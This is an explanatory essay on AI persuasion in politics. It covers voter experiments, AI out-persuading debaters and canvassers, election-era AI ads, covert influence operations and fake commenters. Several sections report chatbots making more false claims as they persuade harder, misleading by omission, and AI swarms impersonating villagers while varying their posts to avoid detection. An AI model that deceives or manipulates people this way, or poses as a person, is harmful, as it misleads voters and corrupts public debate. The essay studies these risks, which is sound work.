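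People usually hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about issues such as planning rules. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters around three national elections and published the results in Nature in December 2025. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

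Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that the effects were smallest in the highly polarised United States, and that chatbots improved opinions of a candidate only among people who had opposed that candidate. Chatbots were also less persuasive when they discussed a candidate's personality instead of policies. They had much more success with a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report double-digit effects. This pattern roughly fits the idea that people are easier to persuade about things they have thought about less.

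Some participants also changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author of both the Nature and the Science papers, put the share at about one in ten in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These figures come from survey answers, which nobody checked against actual votes.

In earlier, more hopeful research, Rand, Thomas Costello and Gordon Pennycook reported in Science in 2024 that dialogues with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect persisted at a follow-up two months later. The exchange about jet fuel and the twin towers is an example of this method. A later experiment that Waldron describes found that AI's arguments also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that most of the effect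 came from the arguments themselves rather than from people treating the machine as an authority. But Costello and colleagues reported in a 2026 preprint that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

### Against debaters and canvassers

For some years, AI seemed about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang, who combined 121 experiments and found that AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes. In December 2025, Argyle still thought the *Nature* and *Science* results showed that AI was a very good persuader "but likely not superhuman".

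Neither of those papers compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did so in four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. The participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of 10 British policy questions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, except for the ordinary survey workers, who got a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. AI's own effect on participants' views was about 13 points.

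| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research; they also chose the issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
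| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after chatting with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, which could easily be chance, and AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

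AI's lead over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length (the estimated lead was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.6). In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. So AI's advantage in these experiments came from how much it could write and how fast.

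The researchers think the number of factual claims explains much of this. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, to four or five. Yet they persuaded as well as the slowed-down AI, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

The fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had collected donations for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised giving by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' figure is too imprecise to show whether AI was twice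 or five times as effective, but AI's lead of about 15 pence is clear.

### Ten minutes in a survey

All these participants chose to take part and were paid. Someone who will discuss immigration with a chatbot for 14 minutes in a survey might not do so after work because a political party has sent a link. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues were unsure how many people would sustain such conversations outside a survey. How many people a chatbot reaches can easily matter more than how persuasive it is. If a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 2% of voters talk to it, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.2 points.

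The participants also heard only one side and gave their opinion immediately afterwards. Real voters would have weeks to hear from the other party, their relatives and perhaps the other party's chatbot. Human campaigns have little effect under those conditions. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, and Argyle notes that the average persuasive effect of a political campaign in the United States is often zero. The same competition may limit AI, although a chatbot that answers each voter's objections has an advantage over a television advertisement.

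It is easier to test how long the effects last. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Among the American voters Lin and colleagues studied, about a third remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to AI or to the human experts 5 to 10 months earlier, and 2,782 responded. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The people from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable influence on what they did with it.

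An effect of 1.9 points after 10 months could matter in a close election if enough people had the conversation. It also weakens the objection that participants were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because few people would keep that up for so long. But a campaign that wanted the full effect would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, or keep reaching them.

People's actions also don't always follow their opinions. Hackenburg's team cites some research which found that conversations packed with information, the best kind for changing opinions, are less effective at getting people to take political action. The charity experiment shows that AI can affect behavior, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small decision, and a vote usually involves loyalties that a donation does not.

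Text may also favour AI, because a canvasser on a doorstep can use their face and voice and see when someone is losing interest. How much this would help is uncertain, since other studies have found that video makes political messages only slightly more persuasive. The chat software also had to stop human persuaders from pasting in prepared paragraphs, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. A real campaign worker would have such paragraphs ready, which might reduce AI's advantage, because that advantage came from speed and length.

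Knowing that they are talking to an AI does not seem to protect people much from being persuaded. Participants in the Nature and Science experiments knew they were talking to one, and they still changed their opinions. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the voters in the Nature study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

### When some of the facts are false

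In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to drop as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive conversations, AI made about 22 claims on average, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. This is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

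Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing claims. The evidence fits this fairly well. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. So the false claims look like a by-product of demanding so many claims. They seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so a campaign interested only in results has little reason to remove them.

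It should be possible to reduce this trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Training open models on the successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries, chatbots instructed to stick to facts made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

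Summaries of the two papers, such as the one by Science Media Centre Spain, tend to attribute AI's persuasive power less to psychological manipulation than to the large number of factual claims it makes. This is partly right. If a chatbot accurately tells someone what a new power station costs and how much electricity it would produce, it is giving them reasons they can check, as the doctor does with the blood-pressure drug.

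False claims are different, because they are not good reasons even when they look like facts. If a campaign tells its chatbot to make things up, the campaign is deceiving voters. A campaign that only asks for as many facts as possible, and gets claims of which 30% are false, is a harder case because it may not intend any voter to believe any particular falsehood. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness seems to fit this campaign well, since the campaign doesn't care whether its method gives people good reasons. It fits the reward model's selection of replies even better, because the people who set that up chose a score that doesn't measure truth.

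People are also bad at noticing the false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones. A participant who gets a new 300-word message the moment he finishes typing can't look up each claim, and a persuader who relies on that is exploiting a weakness, even without clever psychology.

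Even if every claim were true, it would matter why making many of them persuades people. Each claim may add a little weight to the argument, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that a particular person cares about. In both cases people are responding to reasons. But people may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test whether adding true but irrelevant claims also persuades people. If it does, that would be good evidence that the method partly bypasses reasoning.

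A chatbot can also leave things out, and Rand notes that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A barrister who makes only her client's case isn't manipulating the jury, because the jury knows which side she is on and also hears from the other barrister. But someone who asks a chatbot for information may not know that it is arguing for one side.

### Personal data and friendship

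Before these experiments, the most common fear was probably that AI would use people's data to tailor its arguments to each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars agreed that such targeting is persuasive. Some early results with AI supported this view. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages. However, people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

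Tailoring added little when researchers measured changes of opinion. The 2025 experiments tried three methods: giving the chatbot the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it; training models on conversations that included details such as age, education and party; and letting the reward model use those details to pick replies. On average, tailoring added 0.4 points, and no version added more than 1. Lin and colleagues detected no gain, and Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. This may be partly because any conversation is already tailored. A man who writes that he is worried about his heating bill will get a reply about heating bills, whether or not the chatbot knows his age.

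These results are evidence against the idea that a machine could read someone's data and find the words that will control them. They are only weak evidence against Harari's argument, because the close friend he imagines relies on trust and on hints repeated over several months. The participants in these experiments were talking to a stranger, and knowing nine facts about a person doesn't replace trust or repetition.

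Hackenburg's team notes that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already knows, and warns that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people know and trust. This supports Harari's view that intimacy is powerful. For now, it may also protect people from AI persuasion, because they have closer relationships with their friends than with any chatbot.

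Friendliness by itself did not help much. Prompting the 2025 models to use deep canvassing, which involves a lot of listening, made them less persuasive than the basic prompt did. Human persuaders who said they relied mostly on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. But these conversations lasted around 10 or 15 minutes, which is too short for a stranger to become a friend, so Harari could reasonably say that these results don't address his point.

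Repeated conversations may be the more serious worry. Little effect remains 10 months after a single conversation, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening could be influenced again before the previous effect fades. The effects might build up, they might level off quickly, or the user might get annoyed and switch to a different app. Hackenburg's team lists this as a question for future research.

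These experiments don't measure whether a user's attachment to a chatbot gives it influence over the user's politics. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers a companion app for six months, having it occasionally favour one party for half of them, and then comparing the two groups' opinions. They would have to hide this bias from the volunteers until the end, and an ethics board might well object. A less troubling version could use a low-stakes topic, such as which of two charities deserves a donation.

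## Has AI persuasion changed elections or public opinion outside experiments?

There is no good evidence so far that AI persuasion has decided an election or measurably shifted a whole country's opinion. One likely reason is that few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot. American campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterms, but an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections, so those elections didn't really test conversational persuasion, the kind that works best in experiments. Many voters now get political information from AI without any campaign asking them to.

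### From a survey to a country

Suppose a party builds a chatbot that moves people by 10 points, about as much as in the experiments. After a month 40% of the effect is left. If 5% of adults have talked to the chatbot, the average shift across the country is then

10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points.

The first two numbers roughly match the 2025 experiments in Britain. The third is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

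| Share of adults who talk to the chatbot | Average shift at once (points) | Average shift after a month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that people who accept a party's invitation are like survey volunteers, but they may mostly be its supporters, who can't shift much further toward it. It also leaves out the other party's campaign, which may cancel much of the shift.

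An average shift in opinion of 0.2 points here means that one adult in 20 has moved by 4 points. The effect on votes depends on how many of those people started near the middle of the scale.

Stated voting intentions give another rough estimate. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one participant in 25 changed how they said they would vote. If 5% of voters had such a conversation and all the changes lasted, 0.2% of voters would change their vote. Each switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so it could move by up to 0.4 percentage points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by less than that, but few contests are so close.

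### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the cost of AI persuasion. Voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, but most experiments test only whether they accept it, because researchers pay people to take part.

The researchers first tested acceptance, in an experiment with 5,198 people. Some participants chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case, and a control group watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained five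 weeks later. A second experiment compared a newer model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot did no better.

The researchers then worked out the cost of getting people's attention. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, first without pay and then for a dollar. They also priced recruitment through the survey website Prolific and unskippable YouTube advertisements.

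| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of one contact divided by the chance that it persuades someone. For example, the figure for Prolific is $2.39 divided by 0.05, or about $48.

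Chatbots look cheaper here, but the comparison favours them. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, where people look away from the screen. The median answer was 14%. The calculation uses 1%, the lowest answer anyone gave, and makes no such reduction for the chatbots. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than any chatbot in the table. The figure for the advertisement's lasting effect also comes from the three-minute video, which is much longer than a normal advertisement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbots' effect, so the finding that chatbots are cheaper shouldn't carry much weight.

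Their evidence on scale is stronger. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, which is fewer than one in 100. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at that rate, the campaign would persuade about 57,000 people. At $53 each, this would cost about $3 million, a small sum in American politics. The limit is how many people are willing to talk to the chatbot. Even 57,000 may be too high, because the advertisement came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities. The researchers call these people "votes", but the experiments measured support for a policy.

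Chatbots have improved since this study, which prompted Claude to listen and build rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that approach less effective than supplying facts. If a better chatbot doubled the effect, the cost per persuaded voter would halve, but the better chatbot wouldn't by itself make anyone more likely to click on the advertisement.

### The "first AI election"

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election". Experts had warned that AI could flood voters with fabricated evidence of fraud and with deepfakes, realistic fake video or audio of real people. The World Economic Forum called AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat that year, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian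 think tank. Cato describes the impact of AI tools on the election as underwhelming.

American intelligence agencies seem to have reached a compatible conclusion about foreign governments. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) describes a classified assessment completed in 2025. The assessment found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and that Russia's was the most significant and favoured Donald Trump, but it found no evidence that any of them had successfully interfered. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the assessment covers all foreign influence, not only AI, and leaves out what American campaigns did.

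The 2024 campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising. Erika Fowler, who helps run a Wesleyan University project that tracks political advertisements, estimated that about $50,000 was spent on AI-generated ones in the 2024 cycle, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence against the forecasts made for that year, but much weaker evidence about what happens when campaigns use AI heavily.

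### The midterms of 2026

Political campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as two years earlier (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, and looking for AI visuals in the ones it already tracks (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). This must miss some, because 69% of the AI advertisements it had found by September carried no disclaimer. Some of the growth may come from people looking harder, though surely not most of it.

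Spending on AI advertisements is still modest by American standards. The parties and their allies spent $463 million on advertising for Senate races in two weeks of the autumn, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). AI advertisements for all races over the whole cycle came to about 40% of that.

More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes an advertisement from Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, that showed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". El-Sayed won. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign and supporters made several deepfakes of James Talarico, who also won.

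The election results can't tell us whether the advertisements failed. The Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, and Rogers might have lost by more without the Trojan horse advertisement. Paxton won the Republican primary after an advertisement supporting him showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, but his win isn't evidence that the advertisement decided the race.

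The claim that AI advertisements didn't sway voters rests mainly on the judgement of political strategists. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought many of them were too absurd to work, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, found none of them memorable. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could recall no details. They may well be right, though a voter can forget an advertisement and still think a little worse of the candidate. To measure the effect, a campaign could show an advertisement in some randomly chosen districts and not in others, then survey both. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments on ordinary campaigning, which found minimal effects on voters' choices in general elections.

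A larger problem with using the midterms as a test is that AI ads don't involve the back-and-forth of the experiments. An "AI ad" in this count is one that somebody made or enhanced with AI. It may be cheaper than an ordinary ad, and it can show things that never happened, but voters receive it in the same way.

### Fake reporters and a fake institute

Covert influence operations are harder to study because the people who run them try to hide. Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how their own products are used. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such operations.

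The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", mostly targeted Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators used an invented woman named Mia Clark to control a supposed research body, the Social Research Center. They hired local people who interviewed regional experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. OpenAI rated the operation's impact five on a six-level scale, its highest rating yet, because there was evidence that it had led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

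The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write emails pitching them to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen real outlets. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the operation also produced batches of political comments, which attracted little engagement.

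In both cases AI made the writing easier, but the operators reached an audience through an older kind of deception, fooling employees and editors who already had some credibility. The comments had no such help and attracted little notice. Before the midterms, the network analysis firm Graphika saw something similar in three groups of China-linked accounts on X, which drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

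A high rating also doesn't mean that the operation changed public opinion. A politician can comment on a fake story that changes no voter's mind. The operators' own reports aren't much help either. Some of the Russian reports claimed credit for events the operators had nothing to do with, and the operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could plausibly claim. The Iranian operation inflated its results with misleading calculations. People who sell influence have to impress their clients, so leaked or intercepted boasts about swaying an election deserve a lot of suspicion.

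Threat reports can also undercount operations, because a company reports only what it catches. An operator who runs an openly available model on his own computers won't show up in OpenAI's records. Governments may also be looking less carefully now. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the US federal government, the states and industry before the midterms. *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (Council on Foreign Relations) reports that the Trump administration had also cut back efforts to limit foreign disinformation. Finding few operations in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that few exist than it would have been if those efforts had continued at full strength.

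### Asking the machine

A campaign chatbot has to find its voters. An assistant that people already use doesn't have this problem.

Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information. People may trust an answer more than they trust "AI" as a category, or they may use AI for a first look and check elsewhere.

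A small bias in a widely used assistant could matter more than a very persuasive chatbot that few people use. With a reach of 40%, a slant that moved people by just 1 point would shift average opinion by 0.4 points before any of the effect faded. A campaign chatbot that moved people by 10 points but reached 4% of adults would have the same effect. This doesn't show that the summaries are slanted, and many of them presumably give the date of the election or the address of a polling station.

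Political organisations have begun trying to influence what language models say about candidates. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched CampSight, a platform that tracks what models say about candidates and issues and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources models cite most often when people ask about candidates. If a model draws on particular websites, a campaign can try to get its own account onto them. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," the center's director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic. Companies have long done something similar with search engines, and there is no evidence yet of how well it works on voters.

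Whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed depends partly on what voters ask. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 on common falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back on these falsehoods, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who uploads a fake video of a candidate and asks whether it is real may therefore not get a sound answer. The tests examined the chatbots' answers and did not measure what voters learned or remembered.

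### Was the danger exaggerated?

The Cato Institute argues that AI disinformation did not disrupt the 2024 or 2026 elections, despite warnings before each. It says that voters are quite discerning, and that misinformation is a fairly small part of what people see online and is concentrated among those already inclined to believe it.

The argument that false stories reach a concentrated audience is stronger than the argument that voters are discerning. If most people who see a false story already believed something like it, the story can change few minds. Voters spotted the Trojan horse because it wasn't meant to pass for real footage. Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing false claims, which makes it harder to accept that voters are discerning.

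People who still think the danger is serious can answer that the effects are hidden, and small effects are hard to detect. Suppose researchers randomly chose which adults a campaign would invite to chat, and the average effect across everyone invited was 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible, the researchers would need roughly 350,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect, or somewhat fewer if they also surveyed everyone beforehand. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would be far too small to detect it. The operations themselves may also be hidden. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may have been quietly stopped and others noticed only much later. But an effect small enough to stay hidden in this way would matter mainly in very close races. A shift of 5 points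 in national opinion would be difficult to miss, even if its cause were not obvious.

Another reply is that the effects are slow. Influence operations might deepen divisions and distrust over years, or the effects of consulting the same assistant every week might build up. Election results are a poor way to detect either kind of gradual change.

It is also possible that AI persuasion is only now becoming practical. Steinhauser expects that by 2028 nobody will be able to tell AI advertisements from ordinary ones, and that campaigns will use them to target individuals based on their online behaviour. More realistic fakes could well fool more people. There is less evidence for his expectation that targeting will make the advertisements more effective, since tailoring added little in the experiments. The growing number of people who ask AI about elections seems a better reason to expect change,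 because it removes the obstacle that made most of Chen and colleagues' advertisements fail. A party would still have to influence what AI assistants say, or persuade the companies that run them.

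## Can fake people damage public debate without changing anyone's mind?

Fake people can probably damage public debate without changing anyone's mind. A campaign can send an agency millions of comments under invented or stolen names, and the agency then can't tell what the public wants, even if the comments persuade nobody. This happened in 2017, with much cruder technology than today's. There is much less evidence that coordinated AI accounts make unpopular opinions look popular, or that fakes lead people to stop believing genuine evidence.

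### Counterfeit people

The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett argued in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023) that companies that use AI to generate fake people commit vandalism and should be liable for it. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he calls counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and says the law should ban making them.

In the part of the essay that Wadler (2023) reproduces in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, he argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people distract and confuse us and exploit our fears until we go along with our own subjugation. This is close to Harari's argument about democracy as a conversation, and Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist and says it amplified Harari's concerns. The argument also depends on fake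 people influencing what real people think.

The comparison with forged money suggests another way fake people could do harm, even if they persuade no one. A forged ten-pound note buys as much bread as a real one, as long as nobody notices. But once bakers know forgeries are common, they have to check every note or stop taking cash, and honest customers bear part of the cost. Trust between strangers online is similar, because people assume they are dealing with someone who can explain what he means, be embarrassed by a lie and perhaps be sued for it.

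Impersonation can do harm even when its message is true. Suppose an AI system posing as a patient writes that a local clinic kept him waiting for four hours, and four-hour waits there are common. Readers end up with a true belief about the clinic, but they wrongly think they heard it from a witness. If someone asks which day it was, the software will make one up. If the clinic then discovers the fake, it has an excuse to ignore the next complaint, which may come from a real patient.

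This argument doesn't apply to pseudonymous authors who hold the views they publish and can answer objections to them, as the three men who wrote as "Publius" did and could. It also doesn't apply to a chatbot that everyone knows is a chatbot. The argument gives a good reason to object to counterfeit people, but hardly a strong enough one to consider them more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### Fifty new villagers

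Suppose 100 people use a village's online forum, and 60 of them oppose a new bypass. One supporter creates 50 fake villagers who also support it. The forum now has 90 accounts for the bypass and 60 against, so a village that opposes it by 60% to 40% seems to support it by the same margin. No villager has changed his mind, but some opponents may decide that they have lost and keep quiet, and a councillor who reads the forum may vote for the bypass because he thinks most villagers want it.

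People have run fake accounts by hand for years, and software has long been able to post copies of the same message. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more capable version, the malicious AI swarm. This is a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once.

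In the village, one account might pose as a retired teacher who chats about gardening for months before she mentions the traffic. Another might oppose the bypass at first and gradually come to support it. The software could try several arguments and give the one that gets the most replies to the other accounts. Platforms usually find fake accounts by looking for activity that is too similar to be independent, so varied accounts would be harder to catch.

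Agreement among many people is also better evidence when they reached their views independently. If 50 villagers separately report that a junction is dangerous, they probably haven't all made the same mistake. If one man runs 50 accounts that report it, together they provide at most one person's evidence. People are bad at allowing for this even when the sources are real. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on AI and public deliberation, lists "correlation neglect" among the obstacles to good discussion online. This is the tendency to treat sources as independent when they aren't, and so to become overconfident.

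Schroeder and colleagues think that citizens form opinions more from what their peers seem to believe than from evidence. If so, false consensus would eventually change minds as well. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment that gives this some indirect support. After people saw accurate charts of what others thought, supporters of different parties agreed more, and people were more willing to act together. If a true picture of public opinion can have this effect, a false one may well have an effect too. However, the experiment didn't test false pictures, and it is in a working paper by a group that includes Enríquez and both colleagues.

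In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited how fast the operation could work and learn, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. AI could remove the limit on labour, but it wouldn't necessarily bring the operators a wider audience.

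*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper from October on the risks to African countries, reports no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale, although their components are improving quickly. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe would depend partly on whether platforms reward coordinated posting.

One of those harms is driving people out of public debate, which requires no persuasion. A swarm could send a journalist thousands of abusive messages, each different and apparently from a different person. She may stop reporting before anyone works out that a single operator was behind them.

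### Twenty-two million comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to a report by New York's attorney general that Arbel (2021) describes.

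Fake comments came from both sides of the 2017 net neutrality debate. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million and a 19-year-old college student for another 7.7 million, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that 8.5 million fake comments used real people's names and details without their consent. The large internet providers had paid more than $4 million to firms that were supposed to find supporters, but Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) says there was no evidence that the providers knew directly of the fraud.

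That comes to about 50 cents per fake comment, and the student used an automated script. So submitting many comments was already cheap before language models, but varying their wording was not. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, so it was easy to see that something was wrong.

The FCC repealed the rules anyway. Its chairman had supported repeal, so the fake comments from either side probably did not change the outcome. But they outnumbered the genuine comments by more than four to one, which made the raw count useless as a measure of public opinion.

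Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether a language model could supply the missing variety. In 2020, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply. They assumed that a busy legislator wouldn't answer an obviously robotic message.

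Overall, the response rates differed by only 2%. Legislators answered the model's emails on gun control and health policy about as often as the students', and its emails on education slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the model's response rates were about 4% lower. Some of its emails contained odd mistakes, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Newer models should make fewer such errors.

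A legislator's office may answer anyone who seems to be a constituent, so a reply doesn't show that the email influenced the legislator. The experiment shows that individual AI-written emails can pass as genuine, but each legislator received only four or five emails, so it doesn't show what a large number would do.

Kreps and Kriner point out that letters have been useful to politicians partly because they take effort to write. A man who spends an evening writing about his daughter's school probably cares more about it than someone who ticks a box in a poll. If AI can write the letter in ten seconds, his representative can no longer infer this, even if he is real and means every word. This loss requires no fake people and no malice, so it is closer to structural risk than to misuse. (There is a benefit on the other side, since the same tool may allow someone who struggles with written English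 to contact her representative for the first time.)

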